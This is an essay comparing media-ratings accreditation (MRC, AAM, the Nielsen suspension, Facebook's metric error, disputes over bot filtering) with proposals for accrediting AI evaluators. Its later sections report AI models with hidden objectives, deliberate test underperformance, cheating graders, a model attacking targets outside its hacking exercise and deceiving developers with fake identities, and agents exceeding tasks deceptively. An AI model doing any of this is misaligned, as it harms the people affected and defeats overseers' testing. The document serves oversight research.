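An auditor can check a newspaper's circulation against paper invoices and unsold copies. Television programs leave no comparable evidence in viewers' homes, so broadcasters and advertisers pay a research firm such as Nielsen to estimate the audience from a sample. Online, the platform that sells an advertisement often counts the impressions itself, using software that outsiders can't inspect.

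In both cases the figure's reliability depends on the measurer's method, which most advertisers can't judge. American broadcasters and advertisers therefore created a body to inspect the measurers. Users of AI evaluations will need something similar, because a hospital that can't test a model probably can't tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

### How the Media Rating Council began

In 1960 Oren Harris, a congressman from Arkansas, opened an investigation into broadcast ratings. The public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. The hearings embarrassed the ratings firms. The Tow Center's *The role of media measurement “currencies”* quotes a contemporary account of how firms reported audiences to the decimal point when the sampling error was several percentage points, and kept secret how they weighted interviews to produce national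 estimates.

Reporting ratings to one decimal place implied more precision than the samples could support. If a firm samples 1,000 homes and finds that 20% watched a program, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. A program rated 20.4 may well have had a smaller audience than one rated 19.8, yet advertisers would have paid more for time on it.

Harris's committee decided against government regulation, which it thought would be "an unnecessary burden on the Federal Government". By then the industry had set up the Broadcast Rating Council, now the Media Rating Council (MRC), whose first standards took effect in March 1964. The Justice Department reviewed the plan that July and found no breach of antitrust law. The prospect of legislation probably helped rivals agree so quickly.

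### Accreditation step by step

George Ivie, MRC's chief executive, explained the procedure to Congress in *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009). It works roughly like this:

1. MRC publishes minimum standards for how a measurer collects and processes data, what it discloses, and how its software delivers figures to customers.
2. The measurer tells its customers how it works. It has to reveal, for example, where its sample came from, how many people refused to take part, how it fills gaps in the data, and any errors in reports it has already issued.
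3. An outside accounting firm audits the measurer and any contractors it relies on. The report can run to 400 pages.
4. A committee of MRC members discusses the draft with the auditor, considers the measurer's response and votes. A larger committee for that medium then votes, the chief executive makes a recommendation, and the board decides.
5. The accountants return at least once a year.
6. If an audit or other evidence shows a serious breach, the board can suspend accreditation after 30 days' notice.

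The original standards also dealt with invented interviews. Sponsor (1964), a trade magazine, reported that ratings firms should keep their interviewers anonymous but that an accountant could contact the interviewers to verify their work. ABC did not begin contacting subscribers directly in every audit until forty years later.

The measurer pays for its own audit, but MRC holds the contract and chooses the accounting firm, as the Independent Task Force on Television Measurement's *Report of the Select Committee* (2005) explained. An accountant who wants the work again therefore has to satisfy MRC rather than a measurer such as Nielsen. MRC charges the measurer only the direct cost of the audit. Its own income comes from members' dues, which in 2009 were $12,500 a year, or half that for small organizations.

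MRC's members are broadcasters, publishers, online media companies, advertisers and agencies. Measurement companies can't join, so Nielsen has no vote on the standards it must meet. At AAM, by contrast, the publishers being audited hold nearly half the board seats. An MRC member with a vested interest in a case can join the discussion but can't vote. Changing MRC's bylaws takes two-thirds of the whole board, which is a far safer rule than AAM's, where ten votes can be enough.

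But the process is voluntary, and a measurer can sell figures that MRC has not accredited. Ivie was testifying because Arbitron, then the main radio ratings firm, was already selling such figures in several cities, using its Portable People Meter, a device that detects which stations a person can hear. Members also agree in writing to keep the audit report secret, and MRC can't discuss the findings in public unless the measurer and the accountants both agree. An advertiser outside MRC sees the certificate and the measurer's own disclosures.

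### The suspension of Nielsen

Nielsen bases its national television ratings on a panel of households, whose members use a special remote control to record who is watching. The equipment needs regular maintenance, but Nielsen postponed home visits during the pandemic. It later admitted that 9,400 of its 41,000 panel homes had misreported their viewing at some point between February 2020 and February 2021, according to Fortune (2022). Some homes sent faulty signals that made audiences look smaller, and others sent no signal.

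The faulty homes affected the ratings less than their number suggests. At MRC's request, Nielsen ran a simulation for February 2021, which changed the total viewing figures by 2% to 6%, according to TheWrap's *Nielsen Undercounted Viewers During Pandemic, Audit Finds*. MRC said viewing among people aged 18 to 49 was understated by the same range. It then had to correct the networks' trade group, which had misrepresented MRC's analysis of that single month, according to MediaPost's *MRC*.

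Unlike an inflated circulation figure, this error hurt the sellers. If Nielsen missed 4% of a network's viewers, the network would have earned $96 million instead of $100 million from sales based on audience size. Fortune cites industry estimates that the major networks lost billions of dollars. The networks had an obvious interest in a high estimate, but they also had more reason than anyone else to look for the error.

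In August 2021 Nielsen asked for a "hiatus" for its national television service. A hiatus lasts up to six months and can be renewed once, and during it the measurer is unaccredited but not labeled "suspended". Ivie responded that the service also had "deep-rooted" performance problems, according to HispanicAd's *Nielsen to lose MRC accreditation in hiatus period for National Television Service*. On 1 September MRC announced that its board had voted to suspend the service's accreditation anyway. It also suspended accreditation of Nielsen's local television ratings, which had been on hiatus since January, according to Digital TV News' *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services* (2021).

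About a year and a half passed between the first faulty readings and the suspension. Annual audits are evidently too slow for a problem that starts suddenly and affects prices every day.

Nielsen stayed in business even though, according to AdExchanger's *Nielsen Wins Back Its Accreditation For National TV Ratings*, broadcasters and agencies promised to start trading on rival firms' figures. The Media Rating Council (MRC) restored the national accreditation after 19 months. Its statement, *MRC Reinstates Accreditation of Nielsen National Television Service* (2023), listed the exact reports covered and excluded several newer services and the local ratings. Nielsen helped persuade the board by committing to tell customers more about the variability of its estimates, addressing a complaint that Harris's witnesses had made sixty years earlier.

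The suspension probably made Nielsen repair its panel faster, though Nielsen would have resumed home visits after the pandemic anyway. The suspension also left room for competitors. In September 2026, an industry committee separate from MRC recertified Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp as national "currencies", figures that ad buyers and sellers agree to trade on, according to MediaPost's *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'* (2026).

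An audience measure can be useful for pricing ads even if it is inaccurate. The Tow Center observes that media executives often tolerate flaws in a measure as long as no competitor seems to gain from them. If every network's audience is 5% too low, ad prices can adjust. Shared errors in AI evaluation can't be corrected this way. If every evaluator overlooks the same dangerous ability, the public still faces the danger, even though developers may be competing on equal terms.

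Some people in the media industry think MRC is obsolete. In 2025, after MRC accredited a new Nielsen system that adds other data to the panel, the media analyst Evan Shapiro proposed closing MRC, arguing that the only accreditation that matters is "the one you give" to partners who earn your trust. Barrett Media's *What Should the Future of the Media Rating Council Actually Look Like* (2025) quotes the proposal at length. A large agency might be able to use its own researchers to decide which partners to trust, but a small advertiser such as a regional furniture chain couldn't.

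MRC does not grant accreditation automatically. In October 2026 it revoked or denied accreditation for nearly two dozen local markets that Nielsen measures with its Portable People Meter. According to MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026), Nielsen also uses the meter in its national television ratings, to estimate how many people are watching together. An accreditor has to track such connections because a fault in one service can affect another that is still accredited.

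### What counts as an ad impression

When somebody opens a web page, the site often auctions the advertising space while the page loads. Buying platforms bid within a fraction of a second, and the winner's ad goes to the browser. When the ad begins to appear, a piece of code sends a report that counts as one impression.

An ad may be at the bottom of a page that the reader never scrolls down, so the industry also counts "viewable" impressions. Under MRC's usual standard, at least half of a display ad's pixels must be on the screen for one continuous second, or two seconds for a video ad. A person could have seen an ad that meets this standard, but the standard doesn't establish that a person was there.

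Often no person sees an ad, because bots, programs that visit web pages automatically, also load ads. Many bots are harmless, such as those that index the web for search engines, but an advertiser has no reason to pay to reach them. The Media Rating Council (MRC) calls such visits invalid traffic and divides them into two categories, which Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* quotes. Measurers can find "general" invalid traffic with routine checks, such as lists of known bots and data centers. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic includes bots that imitate people, and takes much more analysis to find. MRC avoids the word "fraud" because a measurer can't always tell what somebody intended, as it explained in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025).

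Suppose an advertiser pays $5,000 for a million impressions, or $5 per thousand. Even if the platform's count is correct, 50,000 of those impressions may have gone to bots and another 400,000 may never have been viewable. In that case, people could have seen at most 550,000 of them, and the advertiser paid about $9.09 per thousand of those.

### Facebook's division error

In September 2016 Facebook disclosed that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided the total viewing time, including time from views shorter than three seconds, by only the number of views that lasted at least three seconds.

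Suppose 1,000 people start a video, and 400 leave after one second while 600 watch for 20 seconds. The total is 12,400 seconds, or an average of 12.4 seconds per person. Facebook's method would have divided the total by 600 instead of 1,000 and reported 20.7 seconds, which is 67% too high.

The size of the error depends only on how many people left early. If a share *q* of viewers left before three seconds, then:

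reported average ÷ true average = 1 / (1 − *q*)

The advertising group Publicis told its clients that Facebook estimated the figure had been 60% to 80% too high. By this formula, 38% to 44% of viewers must have left within three seconds. Advertisers who sued Facebook later alleged an overstatement of 150% to 900%, which would mean 60% to 90% had left by then. Both ranges are believable for videos that autoplay as people scroll past, and the error would have varied from video to video.

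Facebook said the mistake had not affected what it charged. The advertisers replied that the mistake had made video ads look more attractive, which led them to buy more. They also alleged, citing internal documents, that Facebook had known about the problem for more than a year before disclosing it. Facebook denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million to settle the case.

No outside measurer could have caught this error, because Facebook held the only complete record of who had watched what. An auditor with that record could have found it in an afternoon by recalculating the average from its definition. Facebook agreed in 2017 to an MRC audit, and MRC later accredited its count of ad impressions. That was progress, but an accurate impression count does not show whether another column in the same report uses the right denominator.

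### The bots that Adalytics followed

Many advertisers pay verification firms such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security to keep their ads away from bots. MRC has accredited all three to detect sophisticated invalid traffic. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyzes advertising data for large brands, reported that ads were reaching bots anyway.

Adalytics obtained the records of three bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes, such as archiving pages and looking for security threats. The bots had visited more than two million websites over seven years, and the records showed which ads they received. The method has a great advantage over ordinary traffic analysis because Adalytics already knew that every visitor was a bot.

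The bots had received ads from thousands of brands. The US Navy's ads, for instance, went to bots that identified themselves as bots and operated from Google's data centers, although code in the ads referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. Adalytics also examined how an IAS tool labeled visits to publishers' sites. The tool labeled as human 17% of the visits by self-declared bots and 77% of the visits by bots that didn't declare themselves. It sometimes labeled the same visit as both human and bot.

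AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* drew on more than a dozen industry sources, who agreed that the bots were among the easiest kinds of invalid traffic to spot. On the day Adalytics published its findings, Senator Mark Warner asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. One question he raised was whether the verification firms' marketing had promised to filter bots in real time (Office of Sen. Warner, 2025).

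DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had confused delivering an ad with charging for it. A verification firm can block a bot before the auction ("pre-bid"), or find it afterwards and remove the impression from the count that advertisers pay for ("post-bid"). MRC requires post-bid removal and treats pre-bid blocking as optional. DoubleVerify said in *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* that it had reviewed all 115 examples in the report. It said that it had no tags in 62 of them, so it had never measured those ads, and that its data for another ten were too old to check. In all of the remaining 43, it said, it had identified the bot post-bid.

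The company also pointed out that more than 90% of the examples came from one bot, URLScan, which does not identify itself as a bot and isn't on the industry's list. This is a fair criticism of the repeated phrase "declared bots", but it might not reassure an advertiser who bought protection from sophisticated bots.

MRC largely took the firms' side. It objected that Adalytics had looked only at filtering before the auction and had misunderstood how advertisers avoid paying for bots, according to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*. MRC had accredited the firms under criticism, so its own reputation was at stake. Adalytics and DoubleVerify both sell services to advertisers, and each gains when the other is embarrassed.

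The defense that advertisers aren't billed for bot traffic helps IAS less, because its tool labeled the same visit both human and automated, and at least one of those labels must be wrong. IAS may still have corrected the labels before anyone paid. DoubleVerify's 43 successes are good evidence about those ads but weak evidence about its accuracy in general. Even if they had been a random sample, they would be consistent with missing up to 7% of bots. No outsider repeated DoubleVerify's review.

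The main factual dispute is whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots. Adalytics says logs and invoices suggested its clients had, while DoubleVerify says it removes such ads from the billable count. Both could be true, because DoubleVerify controls its own count but not necessarily an advertising platform's invoice. An auditor could check by tracing a few hundred randomly chosen, known bot visits to the final bill, including any refunds. Neither company published such a test.

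By late 2026 Adalytics had gone from criticizing the ad industry to also working within it as an auditor. BidSwitch, which connects buyers' and sellers' advertising systems, began to offer its supply partners free Adalytics audits. Rijo (2026) reported this in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* and asked whether an exchange can audit supply that it earns money from passing on.

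DoubleVerify also has a new owner. Nielsen (2026) announced on 30 November that it had completed its purchase of the company, for $2.15 billion according to Manfredi (2026). An advertiser who used DoubleVerify for a second opinion on Nielsen's online figures will now get both opinions from the same group. MRC's 2008 code of conduct defines a conflict of interest as any situation that could impair a measurer's objectivity. This definition is broad enough to cover two measurers with one owner, though the code's example of shared ownership involves a measurer and an MRC member.

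### A wrong figure or a misread certificate

Facebook's average was wrong under any interpretation. In other disputes, the measure may have been sound, but somebody relied on its MRC accreditation for a purpose MRC had never examined.

In 2023, after Adalytics criticized how YouTube ads ran on other companies' websites, a Google executive defended the company partly by saying that MRC had accredited Google's viewability measurement and its defenses against invalid traffic. Those tools don't determine whether an advertiser agreed to appear on a particular site.

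MRC had helped cause such confusion. It said on its website that it had accredited Google for brand safety on YouTube, meaning the controls that keep ads away from offensive material. It did not say that this excluded partner sites, because it thought the words "on YouTube" made that clear. In Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, an MRC official accepted that "we need to be more explicit about what these include and exclude". Google's help page, *Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited metrics*, is more precise, marking each accredited metric separately and warning that the accreditation may not apply to every format.

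The two problems need different remedies:

| Case | What went wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's panel | Nielsen left faulty equipment in homes | Continuous checks on the panel, and quick suspension |
| Facebook's viewing time | Facebook used the wrong denominator | Recalculating the figure from raw records |
| Ads on YouTube's partner sites | Readers could take a certificate for YouTube to cover other sites | Listing exclusions beside the seal |
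| DoubleVerify's bot filtering | Buyers could take approval of its detection to mean that no bot would see an ad | Publishing the test conditions and the expected miss rate |

AI evaluators can expect the second problem even if they do excellent work. An accreditor might approve an organization's tests of hacking ability. If the organization then examines a model's safeguards against biological weapons, the developer could announce that "an accredited evaluator" found them adequate. The announcement would be true, but nobody would have checked whether the evaluator knows enough biology to judge those safeguards.

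### Who could accredit AI evaluators

Applied to AI, MRC's model would be a council of those who rely on evaluations, such as insurers, business customers and governments. The council would set standards, choose the inspectors and decide whom to accredit. Evaluators would have no vote, just as Nielsen has none at MRC. MRC does let broadcasters vote on the firms that measure them, but broadcasters' interests conflict enough with advertisers' to provide some balance. AI developers, by contrast, all prefer evaluators who are easy to satisfy, so they should have no vote on accreditation.

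The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If developers accept it, evaluators won't have to argue for the same basic terms in every contract, and readers will be able to see when a developer refused them. But AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, so an organization could meet them all and still run poor tests. Evaluators also wrote the standard themselves, whereas MRC keeps measurers out of its membership. It is reasonable for evaluators to write the first draft, since few other people know what an evaluation needs, but a separate body should decide who complies.

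Brundage and colleagues would give their proposed accreditation program several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, which would deal with the hacking and biology example. The oversight body above it could revoke accreditation. They want the evaluation field to create the program and policymakers to create the oversight body. This makes sense because evaluators can start comparing their methods now, while a government body would need a law, a budget and staff who understand the work.

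Other proposals would license private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses competing private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, applied a similar idea to AI and would have offered some legal protection to developers that a verifier certified.

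Competition might produce better tests, as its supporters hope, or cheaper and more lenient ones, as it did among Gujarat's pollution auditors, who competed for the factories' business. The outcome depends on whether the licensing body can recognize bad work. Most of the Gujarat auditors could easily have kept a license based on qualifications and paperwork.

Standards bodies have begun to define what an accreditor would inspect. In January 2026 CAISI, through its parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued draft guidance on running and reporting automated benchmark tests of language models. The guidance is voluntary and covers only one kind of evaluation. An international standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems. Those certifiers examine whether a company has sensible procedures,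 which is useful but doesn't show whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

The British government has been more cautious about accrediting organizations. Its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance favored certifying individual professionals first, partly because the field had few settled standards to accredit a firm against. Individual certificates would help customers avoid complete amateurs, but they can't replace an inspection of the organization's work, because a qualified person might still have only three days for the job or use a broken scoring program.

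The hardest practical problem is finding inspectors. MRC could hire large accounting firms, one of which kept a team that worked only on media ratings. Very few people can judge a frontier AI evaluation, and most of them already work for evaluators or developers. If three evaluators take turns inspecting one another, each has a reason to be lenient. The accreditor could reduce this problem by employing a small permanent staff, bringing in academics for particular cases and drawing the second team at random. It should also rely on tests that have a known answer, because these give inspectors less room to be lenient.

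### Testing the evaluator

An accreditor would learn the most by giving an evaluator a system with planted flaws. It might hide a scoring program that marks blank answers as correct, remove a tenth of the logs, or switch the model for a different version halfway through. It could also train a model to fail hacking tests on purpose. The evaluator would know that such tests sometimes happen, but not which jobs were tests.

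Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could study the model's internal workings and training data, discovered the objective. The fourth team had only the access a customer gets, and failed. An accreditor should therefore test an evaluator with the access the evaluator normally has, and state that access on the certificate.

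The accreditor needs to plant enough flaws to distinguish good evaluators from weak ones. Suppose it plants 20 and requires an evaluator to find at least 16. An evaluator that finds 90% of such flaws on average will pass about 96% of the time, while one that finds only half will pass about 0.6% of the time. If the accreditor plants only five and requires four, the weak evaluator's chance of passing rises to 19%. Some of the test systems should have no planted flaws, or an evaluator could pass by flagging everything.

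An evaluator that catches planted flaws may still miss kinds of flaws that the accreditor didn't think to plant. A second team should therefore repeat a random sample of real evaluations without seeing the first team's results. The accreditor has to allow for chance when it compares the two teams' scores. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and both teams make 200 independent attempts, their scores can easily differ by up to nine points. With 2,000 attempts each, a difference of more than three points would need an explanation.

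The second team should repeat some of the first team's tests exactly and design others from scratch. An exact repeat can reveal invented results and careless mistakes, but it will also reproduce a bad method. If the first team gave the model poor instructions, for instance, the second team would get the same low score by copying them. A fresh attempt to draw out the model's ability would show how much the first team had missed. Developers would have to pay for the computing or provide it.

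Some checks need no access to a model. The accreditor could recalculate an evaluator's published scores from its raw logs, a test that Facebook's average would have failed. It could also count the runs the evaluator left out and ask why. Inspectors could read a sample of the transcripts that a program scored, since a program may record a refusal as an inability or accept an answer the model got by cheating.

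The certificate should name the kind of test, the access the evaluator had, the share of planted flaws it found and the date of the inspection. Annual renewal would probably be enough for an evaluator's staffing and finances. Its test methods need a new inspection whenever a new generation of models could defeat them, which may be every few months. The findings about a particular model should expire separately. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. Otherwise a developer could keep citing an accredited evaluator's report on a model it has since changed.

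## Publishing results and imposing penalties

The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) assumes that publishers will exaggerate its findings if they can, so it controls how members quote its reports. It also gives a publisher time to dispute a bad result before releasing it, and it penalizes publishers whose figures turn out to be much too high. AI evaluators rarely have such powers, and developers often have a say in what evaluators publish.

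### What a publisher may say

Publishers usually want to advertise a new circulation figure as soon as they file it, perhaps months before the audit. The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) allows this if the words "As filed with the Alliance for Audited Media, subject to audit" accompany the figure. The statement that AAM later releases carries a similar warning.

A member can attribute figures to AAM only if they appear exactly as in an AAM report, and must name the report and the period it covers. An accurate figure can mislead on its own, so the quotation must also give readers the same impression as the whole report would. The publisher must label every other claim in the advertisement as its own. Such a rule would have made the Woman's Magazine take sole responsibility in 1906 for its claim of "nearly eight million consumers".

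AAM's rules require comparisons to use the same category and period, so a newspaper can compare its Monday sales only with a rival's Monday sales. Similarly, if a newspaper had 90,000 paid copies and 110,000 in total, and a rival had 100,000 paid and 115,000 in total, the first newspaper could not compare its total with the rival's paid copies to appear larger. It would have to compare paid with paid or total with total, and the rival's figure is higher in both categories.

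One exception favors publishers who exaggerate. A publisher may compare its current, unaudited statement with the audited figure for the same period a year earlier. A publisher that sells 96,000 copies in both years but claims 100,000 each time can therefore advertise growth of about 4%.

AAM says its purpose is to report "facts without opinion". A report may show that 8,000 copies went to hotels, but AAM won't say whether a hotel guest is worth less to an advertiser than a subscriber. It also keeps promotional remarks out of the explanatory notes, and publishers can't appeal its edits. This restraint protects AAM from the complaints that Rowell's ratings attracted. It also suits advertisers with different needs, since an airline may value hotel copies that a local supermarket does not. But readers need to know a good deal to use the report. An advertiser who doesn't realize that one cent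 makes a copy "paid" will misunderstand the paid circulation figure, even though it is accurate.

An AI auditor would have to go further than AAM does and publish judgments as well as facts. METR reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were facts, and gave its opinion that none of them was robust. That opinion was probably the most useful thing METR told its readers. An auditor should print its measurements and judgments separately, so that someone who rejects the judgments can still use the measurements.

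### How a publisher can dispute a finding

After its auditors have explained any deductions, AAM sends the publisher a proof of the audit report at least ten days before releasing it. The publisher can't use any part of the proof until the report is released, which stops it from advertising the favorable results first.

A publisher that still disagrees has ten days from receiving the proof to request a second audit, and a competitor that doubts the report has fifteen days from its release to do so.

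An appeal to the board can delay publication. If the auditor's findings are ready before AAM releases the publisher's next statement, the statement has to agree with them. If the publisher refuses to sign, AAM issues its own verified statement. The publisher can appeal against this within a month of the end of the period, and AAM must then hold back both the statement and the audit report until the board decides. AAM tells members in a bulletin that an appeal has postponed the release, but not how large the dispute is.

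A publisher with a bad audit could appeal just to delay the results until advertisers have signed their annual contracts. But if AAM released a wrong figure and the board later corrected it, an honest publisher might never get back the contracts it lost. It couldn't recover the money from AAM either, because members waive most claims for damages.

AAM's chief executive can recall a published report if they have reason to believe it is materially wrong, even without proof. AAM then notifies its members and any directories that use the report. A recall comes too late for advertisers who have already paid based on the old figure, but it stops the publisher from using that figure to sell more ad space.

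### One newspaper's four audits

AAM's response depends on how far the auditor's figure differs from the publisher's. The table tracks a hypothetical newspaper that claims an average circulation of 100,000 every year.

| Year | Auditor's figure | Adjustment | What AAM does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98,000 | 2% | Explains the difference in the audit report, if it considers the difference material |
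| 2 | 96,000 | 4% | Also repeats the explanation in the newspaper's next two statements |
| 3 | 93,000 | 7% | Also reports the case to the board, which may act |
| 4 | 92,000 | 8% | Also puts a prominent notice on the front page of the audit report and the next two statements |

The two statements give an advertiser who missed the audit report another year to notice the explanation. In a periodic report on variations, AAM may also list any publication with a shortfall of 3%. After the fourth audit, the board must consider a penalty, because two consecutive adjustments of 5% or more are an offense in themselves.

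Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, and AAM doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. But, like the tolerance for newsstand estimates, they leave room for exaggeration. A newspaper that overstates its circulation by 2.9% every year never reaches the first threshold. At $20 per thousand copies, an extra 2,900 copies add $58 to the price of a page. If the newspaper sells ten pages of advertising a day on 300 days, it gains $174,000 a year. A publisher could also alternate between adjustments of 7% and 4%, an average of 5.5%, and never get the front-page notice. The board would hear about the 7% adjustments, so this would work only if the directors were inattentive or lenient.

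The rule for newspapers was once stricter. MediaPost reported that in July 2004 the board decided a newspaper would be subject to censure after one adjustment of at least 5%, and magazines and other periodicals only after two in a row. AAM now applies the two-audit test to newspapers too, but it can still charge a publisher with filing false data after one audit, whatever the size of the error.

### Censure and expulsion

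The mildest formal penalty is probation. During probation, AAM's reports on the publication carry a prominent notice naming the rules the publisher broke. The publisher must also disclose the probation wherever it displays AAM's logo.

Censure is harsher. In 2004, ABC censured Newsday, Hoy and the Chicago Sun-Times after false sales at the three newspapers. ABC would audit them every six months instead of annually for two years, and would leave them out of its semiannual summary of circulation for one year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit Board Censures Newsday, Sun-Times*. ABC also publicly identified them as censured. Each newspaper had to submit a plan of action and meet regularly with the board. Under AAM's current rules, the board can add a fine.

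Investors seem to have cared little about the censure. On the day of the report, shares in Tribune, which owned Newsday and Hoy, rose four cents, while those of the Sun-Times' owner fell about 1%. The companies had already admitted overstating circulation, so investors learned little from the censure. The additional audits were probably the most useful part of the penalty because they gave ABC more chances to catch a second fraud.

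Leaving out the newspapers' figures made an industry-wide total less reliable. Poynter's *Ignoring the Elephant in Newspaperland* describes how an industry association reported a 0.9% drop in daily sales for the six months to September 2004, based on 841 newspapers. The association had left out the three censured papers and the Dallas Morning News, also censured by ABC, because none of the four could file a statement. Together they had claimed roughly 230,000 to 250,000 sales that did not exist. Poynter estimated that including them would have made the decline about 50% larger. The association's analyst disputed Poynter's interpretation, but the association had made no adjustment for the missing papers.

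A bureau could avoid this by publishing a censured member's figures with a warning beside them. AAM still excludes censured members from its summary for a year. Because the summary no longer has to include newspapers, this penalty now seems to matter mainly to magazines.

The board can also expel a member. To return, an expelled publisher needs votes from a majority of all directors and must pay its debts and a readmission fee. Expulsion protects AAM's reputation but ends its right to inspect the publisher's books. Two years of frequent audits may be a greater burden than expulsion for a publisher that has cheated.

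### Who judges, who is told and who can sue

A publisher facing a penalty gets the charge in writing and at least ten days to answer. It can attend the hearing and cross-examine witnesses. The judges, however, are directors who work for other members, and any appeal goes back to the same board at its next meeting. These directors do know how publishers sell copies and are hard to fool, and the competitors and advertisers on the board have reasons to be strict. In 2004 the board censured some of the country's largest newspapers, though only after they had confessed. It is less clear that directors would punish a practice common at their own companies. An appeal panel of members who did not sit on the first hearing would keep the expertise without asking directors to review their own decision.

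AAM restricts its notices about violations to members' internal use. For a breach of the publicity rules, it may leave out the details if repeating them would make the damage worse. The notices still reach many of the advertisers and agencies most at risk, because they are members, and the restriction stops publishers from advertising their rivals' minor offenses. But a local furniture store that buys space without joining AAM doesn't get the warning. ABC announced the 2004 censures publicly, so the restriction need not keep serious cases secret. An AI auditor would have to warn the public as well as its members.

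Besides waiving damages for careless audits, AAM's members have accepted other limits on lawsuits. A member that seeks another remedy in court must first exhaust AAM's appeals, and must pay AAM's legal costs unless the member wins. If advertisers sue a publisher and demand AAM's files, the publisher pays for AAM's lawyers. These limits help AAM publish unwelcome figures about much richer companies, but they hurt advertisers who rely on a careless audit.

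An AI auditor needs protection from lawsuits by developers more than from lawsuits by people who relied on its work. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that independent evaluators lack legal protection, and that many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one of the affected developers. It offers legal language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and proposes a center that would pass reports to every company concerned. An audit contract could similarly bar developers from suing over an honest finding, while leaving a hospital or insurer free to claim a limited sum for negligence. A waiver between an auditor and a developer could not bind a third party whom the AI system injured.

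### Who decides whether an AI evaluation appears

AAM's publishers can delay a report but can't veto it. AI developers have often had more control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) asked companies which terms applied to their outside evaluators. The least restrictive option let evaluators publish without approval once the model was released. Under other options, the company could review and possibly redact the findings first, or had promised to publish an independent report in full.

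OpenAI has used some of the more restrictive terms. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts treat anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential. An evaluator that found a dangerous ability in a model OpenAI used only internally would therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding. The contract's terms are also confidential, so the evaluator might not be free to explain why it hasn't published. One excerpt lifts the restriction after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may no longer be in use by then.

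METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published reports after OpenAI's review, so the company approves some of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has refused others.

In September 2026 OpenAI published new principles under which developers would get time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A right to request redactions is much weaker than a right to approve publication, provided the evaluator can refuse. But two months later, OpenAI told NPR that the evaluators working inside the company could publish after OpenAI had redacted confidential information, which suggests that OpenAI makes the redactions itself rather than requesting them.

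AAM has no reason to give publishers time for repairs, because a publisher can't go back and sell copies it failed to sell last year. An AI developer can fix a safeguard, however, and an evaluator that published a working method of defeating it before the fix would be helping criminals. The evaluator can withhold the method until a fixed date, because a developer that decides when the repair is complete can postpone publication indefinitely. The evaluator should still report that the safeguard failed and how long customers had been using the faulty version.

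Developers also choose how to summarize outside work in their system cards. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it reported evaluators' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". AAM's publishers can't omit adjustments they consider irrelevant from their statements. OpenAI did better with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly. It asked outsiders to review its tests, then listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, so readers could see where the two sides disagreed.

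Some evaluators have negotiated better terms. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its current pilot, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce announced before starting its own pilot what it planned to assess and what it expected to publish, so readers will notice if something is missing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims and report the results publicly, which would also let the public know which results to expect.

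### Unwelcome findings in 2026

Evaluators have published results that developers would rather not see. In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR, the report raised concern that leading companies were close to having AI build its successors, and some people called for new regulation.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) criticized a named model that the British institute had tested before release. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The model was told only to complete a hacking evaluation, but it also attacked targets outside the exercise, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute explained that it had simulated every action and switched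 off the safeguards that normally block such activity. A competitor who quoted the result without those two facts would break AAM's rule about leaving the right impression.

Evaluators can avoid needing permission by using public evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some form of deception. Readers can learn from the list what has gone wrong but not how often, since nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

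The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December, reports rates. It had 17 sets of tests and covered 78 models. Gray Swan says it tests each new release and publishes every result, so a developer can't suppress a bad score or submit 27 versions and keep the best. The company keeps its test questions private, dates its measurements, records changes to the site and invites people to report errors.

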